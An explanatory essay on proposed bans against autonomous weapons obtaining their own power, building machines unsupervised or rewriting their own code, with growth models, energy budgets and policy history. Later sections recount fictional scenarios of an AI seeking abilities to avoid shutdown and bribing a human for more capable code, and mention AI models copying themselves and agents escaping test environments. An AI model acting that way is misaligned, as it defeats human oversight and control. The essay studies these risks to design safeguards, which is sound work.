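# Banning autonomous weapons from obtaining their own power, building machines unsupervised, or rewriting their own code

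## What are the three proposed bans, and where do the ideas come from?

An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2013, focusing mostly on whether a person or a machine decides to attack. Three other possible bans address different abilities. The first would stop autonomous weapons from obtaining their own power. The second would stop them, and the systems that control them, from building or equipping machines unsupervised. The third would stop them from rewriting their own code outside a closed test setting. Under all three bans, a weapon that people stopped maintaining would eventually run out of power. Until then, it would build no replacements and would behave as it did when people last approved it.

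### A simple autonomous weapon and an advanced one

The definition is close to the US Department of Defense's, which *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (Sauer, 2016) quotes from a 2012 Pentagon directive. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers and robots work together, says the directive's 2023 update contains the most commonly cited version. It adds that no definition is universally accepted and that autonomy comes in degrees.

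The Phalanx, a gun system on warships, is a simple example of an autonomous weapon under the definition above. It tracks incoming missiles and fires at them without anyone pressing a button, because a human might be too slow. Sauer classed it as automatic, only a precursor of autonomous weapons, because it is fixed to a ship, fires at objects and repeats preprogrammed actions within tight limits. He also conceded that the boundary between the two categories is artificial.

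The Kargu, a Turkish quadcopter (a small aircraft with four rotors), is a more advanced case. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* reported Turkish plans to send a fleet of them against Syrian forces in early 2020, and said that such a weapon, once launched, finds, tracks, selects and attacks targets without human supervision. Both examples still rely on people for supplies. A crew powers and loads the gun, and soldiers charge and launch the quadcopter.

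### The three bans

The power ban would forbid an autonomous weapon to obtain energy that people have not supplied to it. A soldier could change a drone's battery, but the drone could not find a charger, land on it and recharge itself. Some cases fall in between. In April 2015 the X-47B, an experimental US Navy aircraft without a pilot, refuelled autonomously in mid-air. Under this wording the ban would allow that, because people had supplied the energy by filling the tanker and sending it up. The test is whether people released the fuel to that weapon, regardless of who or what carries out the refuelling.

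The production ban would forbid autonomous weapons, or the systems that control them, from making or equipping machines without human supervision. For example, a command program could not count the drones lost in a day, start 3D printers to replace them and have robot arms fit the warheads, all without human approval. The ban would allow an equally automated factory where staff order the batch, watch the line and release the finished drones. The word "equip" matters because arming a machine can be easier than building one. A system could produce weapons without manufacturing any aircraft by strapping explosives to ordinary delivery drones.

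The self-modification ban would forbid an autonomous weapon from altering its own code or learned parameters outside a closed environment. Learned parameters are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a machine-learning model behaves. A closed environment is a test or development setting with no connection to live weapons or outside networks, and changes leave it only after a human has approved them. A drone would break the ban if it retuned its target-recognition model in flight using what its camera had just recorded, which engineers call online learning. The ban would allow engineers to retrain the model on the same footage after the flight, test the result and approve it before loading it onto the drone, even if the new parameters were identical. The ban has to name learned parameters as well as code because enough retuning could make a weapon treat a different kind of vehicle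 as a target without any change to its code.

### Limits on the weapon and rules on the attack

A more familiar kind of proposal governs who decides to attack. In 2020 the campaign group Human Rights Watch called for a treaty against weapons that select and engage targets "based on sensor processing, rather than human inputs", according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls for treaty to ban autonomous weapons* (2020). Taken literally, that treaty would cover the Phalanx, which complies with all three of the other bans.

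A drone that recharges itself for months but needs an operator's approval before every shot would satisfy the Human Rights Watch rule. It would also fall outside the power ban, because a weapon that needs approval to fire is not autonomous. This looks like a real gap in the bans as worded, since Sauer observed that full autonomy may require only flipping a software switch. To close it, drafters would have to extend the power ban to remotely operated weapons that could quickly become autonomous.

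Safety by design means building a system so that a dangerous behaviour is impossible or hard, as well as forbidding it in rules of use. For example, a drone cannot recharge itself, whatever its software does, if its battery charges only after someone has taken it out of the airframe. If the drone had an ordinary charging socket, preventing it from recharging itself would depend on a regulation against using the socket.

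Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, listed such requirements for intelligent machines, including lethal autonomous ones. They started from general principles about what robot builders "should" do and replaced them with specific technical measures: a unique identifier for every machine, type approval by an authority (as for cars), a secret cryptographic key in tamper-resistant hardware, signed logs, and a computer-checkable proof from the producer that the software meets its specification.

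The demand for a proof stems from a theorem by Englert and colleagues. It concerns programs that always finish quickly, within *c·n + c* steps on an input of length *n* for some fixed number *c*, and that contain one marked instruction, say the one that releases a weapon. No algorithm can tell correctly, for every such program, whether some input would make it reach the marked instruction. Englert and colleagues relied on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide for every program whether it ever stops. Given any program B, they construct a quick program that, on an input of length *n*, imitates the first *n* steps of B and jumps to the marked instruction if B has stopped by then. Some input reaches the instruction exactly when B eventually stops, so a perfect checker for quick programs would solve the halting problem.

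Inspectors can't count on a universal checking tool, so the producer has to supply a proof for its own particular program. That proof covers the program as it stood when the proof was written. If a weapon rewrites itself in the field, the proof no longer applies, unless it also covered every change the weapon could make to itself. The result from Englert and colleagues therefore gives the self-modification ban a respectable engineering argument, though they did not draw this conclusion themselves. They recommended none of the three bans, and their first preference was that nobody develop lethal autonomous weapons at all.

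### Where states discuss autonomous weapons

The main forum for talks on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict or prohibit particular weapons. One protocol banned blinding lasers preventively. Detailed talks take place in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (the "expert group"). The group works by consensus, and Human Rights Watch (2022) complained that major military powers had used this rule to block proposals for a binding treaty that most states supported. The CCW's next Review Conference is due in November 2026.

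Apart from these talks, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to check whether a new weapon is legal before using it. This check, called a weapons review, also assumes that the weapon will not change. Lawyers examine one version, and a weapon that later alters its own targeting model is no longer quite the version they examined.

### Weapons that outlast their orders, and machines that multiply

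The bans come partly from the fear that a weapon will keep operating after the people who launched it have lost contact with it or changed their minds. Jones (2020), in *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, warned of highly lethal systems that nobody can control or recall after launch. (FLI is the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for a treaty.) Sauer expected autonomous weapons to operate for long periods and perhaps to learn and adapt while doing so.

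In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross came close to proposing the self-modification ban. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that they asked states to prohibit weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict, whether the unpredictability comes from the design or arises during use. A weapon that learns in the field could easily fall under that description. The two bans overlap only partly, because a weapon can be unpredictable without ever changing a parameter.

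The power ban follows less directly from the same fear. Jones listed autonomous refuelling of aircraft, along with take-off and landing, among the military uses that raise no concern, because the debate had been about the decision to take a human life. That fear supports a power ban only if endurance is itself part of the danger.

A sceptic's objection gives some support for adding the ban on weapons obtaining their own power. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, a 2020 essay by a writer for the Future of Life Institute, argues that swarms of small armed drones could amount to weapons of mass destruction. A sceptical reader replied that people under such an attack would only have to wait until the drones ran out of energy, probably within minutes. That limit is part of the present safety margin, and a drone that could recharge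 from whatever it found would remove it.

Another source is the rules proposed for self-replicating machines. Long before the current debate, the Foresight Institute's guidelines for molecular nanotechnology proposed keeping such machines dependent on supplies that do not occur in nature. Writers on autonomous weapons have mostly treated multiplication as a question of cost and scale. The Future of Life Institute's *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* argues that the harm an owner can do depends on how many weapons the owner has, and no longer on how many people are available to operate them. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* lists very cheap manufacture, at under one dollar per drone, among the conditions under which autonomous weapons become a global catastrophic risk. Both works assume that people do the manufacturing, while the production ban also addresses cases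 where the weapons, or the software commanding them, determine how many are built.

Sauer came closer to that case when he imagined disposable, 3D-printed units with their intelligence spread across a swarm. He concluded that arms control should focus more on limiting practices than on counting hardware. All three bans fit that advice, though he proposed none of them.

### The Beijing statement and the Global Call

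The wording closest to the three bans comes from general AI safety. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the participants included Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. They signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which sets out five limits that no AI system should cross.

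Under the heading "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", the signatories said that no AI system should "be able to" copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval ...". This covers both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability. Two details of the wording matter for weapons. The phrase "be able to" makes this a limit on capability, in the spirit of safety by design. The wording also requires assistance as well as approval, so a system that rewrote itself with permission but without human help would still break the rule.

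The Beijing line needs some adaptation to apply to weapons. It would allow a command program to print a thousand simple drones, because none of them is as capable as the program itself, but the production ban would forbid this. The self-modification ban covers any alteration, even one that makes the weapon worse, while the Beijing line concerns improvement. The Beijing line is stricter in the laboratory because it has no exception for closed environments.

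Another of the five limits, "Power Seeking", concerns influence over people and events rather than electricity. Under it, no AI system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". A drone that recharges from a stolen charger gains very little influence of that kind. The only limit that mentions weapons concerns help with designing weapons of mass destruction.

The statement places the burden of proof on developers, who should show convincingly, through testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof, that their systems will not cross the lines. A later statement from the same series, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, calls for developers of the most advanced AI to demonstrate this to their national authorities.

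The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations had signed, according to the campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), which cites the agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents. The Call asks governments to agree internationally, by the end of 2026, on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". It names no specific red lines, but the campaign's answers to common questions give examples. They include weapons that kill without meaningful human control and, listed separately, AI systems able to replicate or "significantly" improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, without defining how much improvement is significant.

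Loss of control and lethal autonomous weapons are typically treated as separate topics. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), for example, has a chapter on each.

No known text proposes all three bans for weapons. The 2020 essay on catastrophic risk suggested prohibiting certain classes of weapon, with rules on proliferation, tracking, attribution and human control for the rest. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommended barring autonomous weapons from combat without a meaningful human presence on the same battlefield. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeats the recommendation, which would not limit how weapons recharge, multiply or learn. The production and self-modification bans are best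 read as adaptations of the Beijing line on replication and improvement. The nearest precedent for the power ban is the dependence on artificial supplies in the Foresight guidelines, which were about nanotechnology.

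## What danger would the bans prevent, and what would they leave untouched?

The three bans guard against a force of autonomous weapons that no longer obeys its owners and does not eventually stop by itself. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, defined a loss of effective control as when an autonomous system no longer behaves as its operator intends. The possible damage then depends on how hazardous the system's task is and how long it runs before a person corrects it or it stops by itself. If nobody can correct it, it can keep doing damage until it stops by itself.

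### How the scenario would unfold

Suppose an army fields 10,000 small drones, each with one explosive charge. They fly from containers that can recharge them, a command program assigns their search areas, and an automated workshop can print airframes and fit warheads. One day the drones do not obey the order to return.

Scharre lists hacking, enemy manipulation, software errors and unexpected interactions with the surroundings among the possible causes of such a failure. Drones of one type share their software, so a single fault could affect thousands of them at once. None of the three bans would reliably prevent this first step, though the self-modification ban would remove one cause, untested changes that a weapon makes to itself.

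Next, the force has to keep itself powered. Alexey Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, gives small drones about ten minutes of battery life and a range of one or two kilometres. He estimates that drones with solar cells would rest most of the time and probably cover no more than 10 km a day, but could roam for a long time if they got lost on a battlefield. He compares stray drones to landmines, which harm civilians decades after a war, except that drones can move and look for new targets. The power ban blocks this step, because the drones stop flying once they have used the charge people gave them. It is less effective against drones that wait, since a parked drone that wakes only when a sensor detects movement could make one charge last much longer.

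Recharging does not replace ammunition, however. A drone that explodes on its target can attack only once, and Scharre's most extreme case ends when the weapon runs out of ammunition. To keep attacking, the force must replace what it uses up, so the command program starts the workshop without human approval. The production ban blocks this step, whether the workshop builds new drones or only arms existing ones.

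Finally, the drones retune their target recognition on what they have filmed, and after some weeks they attack kinds of vehicle that they ignored in every test. The retuning also makes them harder to stop. Engineers with an identical drone can look for decoys or radio signals that fool it, and whatever works on that drone should work on the whole force. They lose this advantage if the drones in the field have changed, which the self-modification ban would prevent.

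### What replacement does to the numbers

A simple model shows how much the size of a machine force depends on production. Let *N* be the number of working machines, *b* the share that unsupervised production adds each day, and *d* the share that gunfire, crashes and wear remove each day. *N* changes by (*b* − *d*)*N* each day, so a starting force of *N*₀ becomes *N*₀(1 + *b* − *d*)^*t* machines after *t* days.

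Take 10,000 machines and losses of 5% a day. With no production, 10,000 × 0.95³⁰ leaves about 2,150 machines after 30 days. With production of 6% a day, 10,000 × 1.01³⁰ gives about 13,500. The gap widens with time:

| Unsupervised production | Machines after 30 days | Machines after 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,150 | 1 |
| 4% a day | 7,400 | 1,600 |
| 6% a day | 13,500 | 60,000 |
| A fixed 600 a day | 11,600 | 12,000 |

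Whether *b* is larger or smaller than *d* matters most. A partly effective production ban that cut output only from 6% to 4% a day would still turn growth into decline, but the force would take about 69 days to halve, compared with two weeks if production stopped completely.

Counting surviving drones understates the harm if the drones are single-use. Over 30 days at 6%, the workshop builds about 20,900 new drones. The force can then make nearly 31,000 attacks in total, although people supplied only enough drones for 10,000.

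The model overstates the force's growth in one respect. It sets production at *bN*, so output grows with the number of machines. That happens only if the machines also build more workshops, and exponential growth would require a whole supply chain that runs without people. A single captured factory has a roughly fixed output. If it made 600 drones a day, the force would level off at 12,000, where daily losses equal daily output. The force would shrink again as soon as someone cut off the factory's electricity or its deliveries of motors and explosives.

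The model also leaves out the drones' need for power. With ten-minute batteries and nowhere to recharge, the original 10,000 drones would all be on the ground within the hour, whatever the values of *b* and *d*. The power ban therefore acts fastest against small electric drones. This doesn't hold for drones with small combustion engines, which Turchin thinks could have a range of about 1,000 km. Production matters more for these drones because they can stay in the air long enough for defenders to shoot many of them down.

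### One failure can undo several bans

If the ban on self-rewriting code failed, the other two bans could fail with it. Turchin mentions simple restrictions that would make drones safer, such as switching off after ten hours or staying inside a defined area. If these restrictions are written in code, a weapon that can rewrite its code can delete them. It can also delete a rule against using chargers, and a command program that can rewrite itself can delete the check that makes the workshop wait for human approval.

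Suppose, for illustration, that the lock on charging and the lock on production each have a one-in-ten chance of failing in a runaway force. If the failures are independent, both locks fail in one case out of a hundred. But if both locks are software, and the most likely way for either to fail is a rewrite of that software, they will usually fail together, and the chance of both failing is close to one in ten.

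A physical limit, such as a battery that can be charged only outside the airframe, still works if a machine rewrites its own code. A workshop with no warheads cannot arm anything, whatever its code. But a physical limit restricts only the machines built with it. A force that could build drones unsupervised could add charging sockets to the next batch, or build a robot arm to swap batteries. The production ban therefore protects the physical limits, much as the self-modification ban protects the software limits. The self-modification ban also has to be enforced partly in hardware, because otherwise a machine could rewrite the code that blocks changes.

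It also makes sense to put the limits inside each weapon, not only in the program that commands them. In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an AI that alters its own code while running could crash, and that if it halts or loses control of its autonomous weapons, they could continue to wage war. Turchin and Denkenberger had in mind an AI trying to take over the world, but the point applies just as well to a crude command program. Switching off the program may leave thousands of drones carrying out its last instructions.

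### How plausible is the scenario?

The published estimates mostly concern a neighbouring danger, mass attacks that people order. Turchin gives four conditions under which autonomous weapons could become a global catastrophic risk:

- General AI arrives late, compared with narrow AI and manufacturing.
- Drones become extremely cheap.
- Defences against drones lag behind.
- Militaries come to see swarms as a strategic weapon that can kill civilians.

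He puts the chance of human extinction through drone swarms at 1%, though he gives no calculation. He thinks drones are much more likely to contribute to a catastrophe with several causes, such as a world war.

The price of each drone matters because so many would be needed. Turchin assumes ten billion people, one drone for each and a price of $30, which comes to $300 billion before delivery costs. He treats $100 billion as the most a superpower would pay, so the price would have to fall to $10. Delivery would also be a problem, because a billion drones of 100 grams each would weigh 100,000 tonnes, and he thinks only large cargo ships could carry them.

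Turchin's first condition is hard to reconcile with the runaway force. He included it to answer the objection that superintelligent AI will appear before anyone can build large swarms. But a force that ran its own factories would need very capable AI. In a world where drones are the main worry, they would probably still need people to build them.

In a book chapter on military AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke set the threshold for a global catastrophe at a million deaths across several regions. They concluded that drone swarms were unlikely to reach it in the near future, partly because states already have other ways to kill on that scale. They cite Anthony Aguirre's estimate that drones costing $100 each could cause 100,000 casualties for $40 million, if half of them succeeded and delivery doubled the cost. A Minuteman III nuclear missile with its three warheads costs about $48.5 million.

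The supply of drones is another barrier to catastrophic attacks. Maas and colleagues cite a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade, but that figure is now a poor guide. Ukraine and Russia have both used loitering munitions (drones that circle, find a target and crash into it) in large numbers, according to *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*. On Aguirre's assumptions, a million casualties would take two million drones, less than half the number of consumer drones sold in 2020. Maas and colleagues concede that catastrophic attacks could become feasible if the whole commercial drone industry switched to making weapons.

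A runaway force would face these barriers without human help. It would need motors, chips and explosives, and the mines and chemical plants that supply the materials for them. Some AI models have copied their own software in tests, but copying files is much easier than making a motor. The first step of the scenario has closer parallels. AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026, though they were programs on computer networks and had no weapons.

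The best description of machines running a whole supply chain is fictional. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sketches five ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans, presented as possibilities without probabilities. In one story, private companies own fleets of robots by 2029 that mine and manufacture enough to produce more robots, which then do the same. This meets the condition for exponential growth in the population model.

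Those robots never escape, however, and the companies' leaders stay in charge. The leaders come into armed conflict with governments, and one company eventually releases lethal pathogens from drones. The production ban would barely affect this industry, because people supervise it and its robots begin as civilian machines. It would apply only if the systems controlling the companies' weapons started making or equipping machines by themselves.

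There is also a dispute about how much time a runaway AI would have. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans*, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, argued that AI could not easily wipe out humanity. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replied that an AI beyond human control would have billions of years to carry out a plan. The reply assumes that the AI could keep its machines running without people. The bans would deny that ability to autonomous weapons, but not to data centres or civilian robots.

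On this evidence, a force that supplies itself and grows looks unlikely. It is much more plausible that drones could lose contact, recharge from whatever they find and keep searching for targets for weeks, which would require no mines or factories. Ten thousand single-use drones could kill thousands of people, which is far below the threshold that Maas and colleagues used but still a good reason to prevent this. Most of the protection would come from the ban on weapons obtaining their own power.

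### Harms that need no loss of control

The strongest objection to the bans is that most of the harm people fear from autonomous weapons does not require any of the banned abilities. A drone built in a supervised factory could kill civilians on its first flight, using a battery that a soldier charged and code that nobody had changed since its approval. The attack would comply with all three bans and could still be unlawful.

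Misuse by governments is a related problem. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* deliberately assumes that the weapons work well and cause no more civilian casualties than conventional war. It still expects wars to become more frequent, because a government that loses machines instead of soldiers faces less political opposition at home. It also warns that a tyrant could use such weapons in place of troops, and that war crimes are easier to hide when few people are on the battlefield. Better engineering does not solve this, because more capable weapons make aggression even easier.

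Wars between states can also escalate when weapons follow their instructions. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, governments program fleets of tens of millions of drones to enforce their red lines. One border violation sets off an automatic counter-attack, which crosses a deeper line on the other side, and leaders who try to reverse the process look weak. The bans would not prevent this war, though they would have some value late in the story, when the machines keep fighting as the population dies out. Turchin and Denkenberger compare a war between two military AIs to the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010 and suggest that stability could break down within minutes or even milliseconds. Whether the drones could recharge themselves would make little difference to a breakdown that fast.

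Maas and colleagues found a much greater potential for global catastrophe where military AI meets nuclear weapons. For example, an AI early-warning system might raise a false alarm, a failure Turchin and Denkenberger also discuss. The bans would leave this danger untouched, because such a system can help start a nuclear war while running on mains electricity, building nothing and never changing a parameter.

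The bans also do little to stop people from helping a rogue system. In another story by Critch and Tsimerman, an AI that makes social-media content asks a robotics company for drones and humanoid robots to play sports, and the company supplies them at a discount for the publicity. The AI later seeks wider abilities because people might switch it off or cut off its electricity. It sends a robot with a bag of cash to an employee of another AI company, who hands over the code of a more capable system, partly for the money and partly out of fear. When war breaks out, a significant fraction of humanity sides with the machines.

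The power ban does not apply while the helpers keep supplying the energy. The production ban has a similar gap if the supervisors do what the machine asks. Critch and Tsimerman describe employees who carry out an AI's instructions because the law does not let robots do the work. They serve only as a rubber stamp. A factory with supervisors like these would technically comply with the production ban.

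Turchin and Denkenberger think human help is the more likely route to a dominant AI. An AI that revolted early would have to escape its owners while it was still improving itself. An AI that worked with a military would have fewer enemies, and its owners could repair it when it got stuck. It might turn against them only after they had taken power together. This is speculation about systems far more capable than a drone's targeting software, but it suggests that a rogue system would have good reason to stay within the bans as long as people were willing to supply it.

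A defender of the bans can answer that they complement a rule of human control, which requires people to judge a weapon's use of force and be able to limit it. The bans would limit the damage when that control failed.

Requiring human control is a good answer to unlawful targeting because it deals with the problem directly. It is a partial answer to escalation, since a person who must approve each attack slows the exchange down, unless that person has orders to approve everything. It does not prevent misuse by governments, because a dictator can keep every drone under firm human control, and that control is what makes the drones useful to him. It also does not solve the problem of willing helpers, who may be the people whose approval the rule requires.

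The case for the bans is most convincing where human control is weak in practice. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* warns that having a human "in the loop" increasingly means pressing a "go" button with little insight into what the weapon is doing or why. A drone that cannot recharge itself will come down when its battery runs out, even if its operator has stopped paying attention. The bans are therefore worth having as a backstop, but they are a poor substitute for human control.

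## What would a ban on external power access forbid?

The power ban would allow an autonomous weapon to use only the energy that people supply. It would not affect a missile that burns fuel it carries for a few minutes, but an armed boat that sails on the wind for months would need a new design.

### Where a weapon can get its energy

Most weapons carry all their energy from the start. A battery or fuel tank usually lasts minutes or hours, but a nuclear reactor can last so long that running out hardly matters. Russia claimed to have tested two nuclear-powered weapons in October 2025. Its chief of general staff said one of them, the Burevestnik cruise missile, flew 14,000 km in 15 hours, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025). The other was Poseidon, a nuclear-capable torpedo. In a transcript quoted by the naval news site Navy Leaders, President Putin said it left a submarine and ran on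 its reactor "for a certain period of time". Reuters' *Putin says Russia tested Poseidon nuclear-capable super torpedo* (2025) calls Poseidon essentially autonomous but says few details are confirmed. Neither weapon takes energy from outside, so the power ban as defined would allow both.

Some machines collect energy from sunlight, wind, waves or plants. Machines can also draw on things people have built, such as charging stations, power lines and other people's fuel tanks. For example, researchers at the University of Southern Denmark built a 4.3 kg inspection drone that grips live power lines and charges from them. In tests at a Danish airport, it operated for over two hours and recharged five times, New Atlas reported. The charging power rises in proportion to the current in the line, according to UAS Vision's *Autonomous Overhead Powerline Recharging for Uninterrupted Drone Operations*.

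Whether people can cut off the power supply matters a great deal for safety. A crew can unplug a charging station. A utility would have to cut power to its own customers to stop a drone from charging off power lines, and nobody can shut off the sunlight that a solar-powered drone uses.

### A robot designed to burn plants

The Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot (EATR) was an attempt to build a military vehicle that finds its own fuel. Robotic Technology Inc.'s *Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot (EATR) Project* dates the company's idea to 2003. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later funded the project through a programme for small businesses. Biodiesel Magazine reported a budget of $850,000.

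The robot would use cameras and laser scanners to find vegetation, cut it with a saw held by a robotic arm, shred it and burn it in a furnace. The heat would make steam to drive an engine, and the engine would charge a battery. The company's president worked out the energy in a slide presentation, *EATR* (Finkelstein, 2010). Dry vegetation holds about 2 kWh per pound, so 150 lb (68 kg) holds 300 kWh, about as much as 8.3 gallons of petrol. That would take a vehicle like a Humvee 100 miles (160 km). If the robot kept watch from one spot and turned a quarter of the heat into electricity, 15 lb would run its sensors and computers for about ten hours.

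The 150 lb figure is optimistic, because much of what a robot cuts in the field is fresh and wet. According to Finkelstein's table, the same journey takes 500 lb (227 kg) of freshly cut plants. But gathering the plants would use little energy. He estimated that the robot could take in 150 lb in about 15 minutes, and a 10 kW brush mower uses 2.5 kWh in that time.

The robotics looked harder than the energy supply. Scientific American's *Biomass-Fueled Robot to Chow Down On Veggies, Not People, Makers Insist* reported in July 2009 that the developers still had to work out how the robot would tell plants from other things, break them up and load them into the furnace. The title refers to news reports that the robot might eat corpses, which its makers denied.

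Cyclone Power Technologies built the biomass engine system and delivered it to the University of Maryland for coupling to the robot, according to Engadget's *EATR's engine officially complete, and this robot's one step closer to reality* (2010). But in the planned proof of concept, the engine would only have charged the battery for the sensors, computers and arm, not moved the vehicle.

Gizmodo's *Remember EATR, the Military Robot That Was Supposed to Eat Humans?* later concluded that "as far as we know" the plans were scrapped, but Robotic Technology Inc. still lists EATR among its current projects. Published sources support the claim that the engine worked, but not that a vehicle ever fueled itself.

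EATR is still a useful test for the ban because its makers wanted what the ban would forbid. Finkelstein promised a robot able to "occupy territory and perform missions with sensors or weapons indefinitely". He also suggested using it as a mobile generator for swarms of smaller combat robots. EATR could be unarmed in that role, but autonomous weapons that charged from it would break the ban because no person had supplied the energy.

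### Machines that stay out for weeks

Solar aircraft have come much closer to indefinite operation than EATR did. Zephyr, a very light solar aircraft that flies in the stratosphere, holds the endurance record. Its maker, the Airbus subsidiary AALTO (2025), reported a flight of 67 days, 6 hours and 52 minutes that ended on 28 April 2025.

Skydweller, a much heavier solar aircraft with a 72-metre wingspan, carries radar and cameras to watch the sea. Its maker, Skydweller Aero (2026), reports that in spring 2026 it flew for 8 days and 14 minutes, including four days in a US Navy exercise. On the way home it met violent air currents and needed more power than expected to hold its altitude. Its batteries drained and it came down in the sea northwest of Cancún, although the sun had risen and its panels were working again. Machines that collect their own energy can still run out, but bad weather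 is not a reliable way to stop a weapon.

Both aircraft were unarmed, but the Surveyor, a 20-metre vessel without a crew, has carried weapons. It sails mainly on the wind, with help from solar panels and a diesel generator, according to Army Recognition, a defence news site. Its maker, Saildrone, says it can stay on station for months, and also sells it for seabed mapping and surveillance. Saildrone (2026) announced in August 2026 that a Surveyor had fired two missiles during a US Navy exercise. The Navy launched them with a remotely operated combat system, so the launches did not make the Surveyor an autonomous weapon.

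Small drones can also keep working for long periods by returning to an automatic dock in a container, recharging and taking off again. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit chose six companies to demonstrate, by October 2026, containers that launch and recover drones, according to Defense Daily's *DIU Selects Six Vendors To Demonstrate Containerized Drone Launch And Recovery*. Army Recognition reported that DARPA wants containers that can also recharge up to 500 drones, for missions that include strikes.

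### An energy budget for a small drone

A quadcopter that draws 200 W in flight from a 100 Wh battery can fly for 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5 hours, or 30 minutes. Full sun delivers about 1,000 W per square metre, so a 0.1 square metre solar panel that turns 20% of sunlight into electricity would produce 0.1 × 0.20 × 1,000 = 20 W and refill the battery in five hours. A sunny place gets roughly five hours of full sun a day, so the panel could power about one 30-minute flight a day.

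This calculation underestimates charging time because it ignores the panel's weight and drag. A University of Washington multicopter needed three hours in the sun for five minutes of flight, according to DroneXL (2025), a drone news site. That is 36 minutes of charging per minute of flight, compared with ten in the example.

A dock that charges the same quadcopter at 200 W fills the battery in half an hour. The drone can then fly for 12 hours a day, 24 times as long as with the solar panel. For small drones that need to keep flying, a ban on solar panels would therefore achieve much less than a ban on using chargers and power lines.

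Solar panels matter much more for drones that sit and wait. Khrystoforov reported in *Russian FPV drones with solar panels spotted on front line* (July 2025) that Russia had fitted panels to some of its FPV drones, small attack drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. The Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov said the panel can't power the drone in flight but lets it wait longer in ambush. Small Wars Journal's *Solar-powered ambush drones can wait for targets like land mines* (2025) included a description of them as a new type of land mine. A person flies these drones, but a drone that chose its own targets would have the same energy budget.

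Even without a solar panel, a drone could in theory wait in position for up to a week, according to the drone maker RSI Europe. On a 100 Wh battery, lasting a week means drawing about 0.6 W. If the drone keeps 17 Wh in reserve for a five-minute attack, it can wait for nearly six days. With the panel from the example, it would collect about 100 Wh on a sunny day and use about 14 Wh, so it could wait until its parts wore out. The power ban would cut the time the drone could threaten a road from years to less than a week.

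The ban would also matter for aircraft with large wings, which need so little power for their weight that sunlight can keep them up for days. Skydweller weighs about 2,550 kg, including 635 kg of batteries, and its solar panels produce up to 100 kW, according to DroneXL (2025). If the batteries hold 250 Wh per kilogram and have to last through 12 hours of darkness, the aircraft can use about 13 kW, or 5 W per kilogram. A 1.5 kg quadcopter drawing 200 W uses more than 130 W per kilogram because its rotors have to hold up its whole weight, so sunlight gives it only one short flight.

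### Three ways to word the ban

Drafters could write the ban in at least three ways:

- **No harvesting.** A weapon may not collect energy from nature, or from equipment that nobody provided for it.
- **No unattended recharging.** A weapon may take on energy only while a person attends to it.
- **A time limit.** A weapon must stop working a fixed time after a person last renewed its permission to operate. The examples below use 24 hours.

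The table applies each wording to three difficult cases, assuming that all the weapons choose their own targets.

| Case | No harvesting | No unattended recharging | 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar surveillance aircraft, later armed | Forbidden once armed | Forbidden once armed | Allowed if a person renews it daily |
| Dock for interceptor drones | Allowed if people supply the dock's energy | Forbidden unless staff attend every recharge | Allowed if a person renews it daily |
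| Poseidon | Allowed | Allowed | Must stop after 24 hours unless a renewal reaches it |

The surveillance aircraft is lawful under every wording if it is unarmed. If its owner adds missiles and lets it choose targets, the harvesting rule would require the owner to remove its solar cells, which in practice means scrapping it. The owner could avoid this by having an operator approve each shot, unless the rule also covered remotely operated weapons that could quickly become autonomous.

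The time limit would let the armed aircraft keep its panels. A flight as long as Zephyr's would need 67 renewals. The rule would also have to define "stop", because an armed aircraft that switched off could fall on a town. A better rule would require the aircraft to disarm its weapons and then fly to a chosen landing place.

The dock is a harder case because interceptor drones must destroy incoming drones, often at night and with little warning. If staff had to attend every recharge, the defence would slow down when it was busiest. The harvesting rule is more practical, but once people have connected a dock to the mains, the rule would let it supply drones for years without another human decision. Solar panels on the dock would also defeat the rule's purpose unless the wording covered energy that a dock harvests for its drones.

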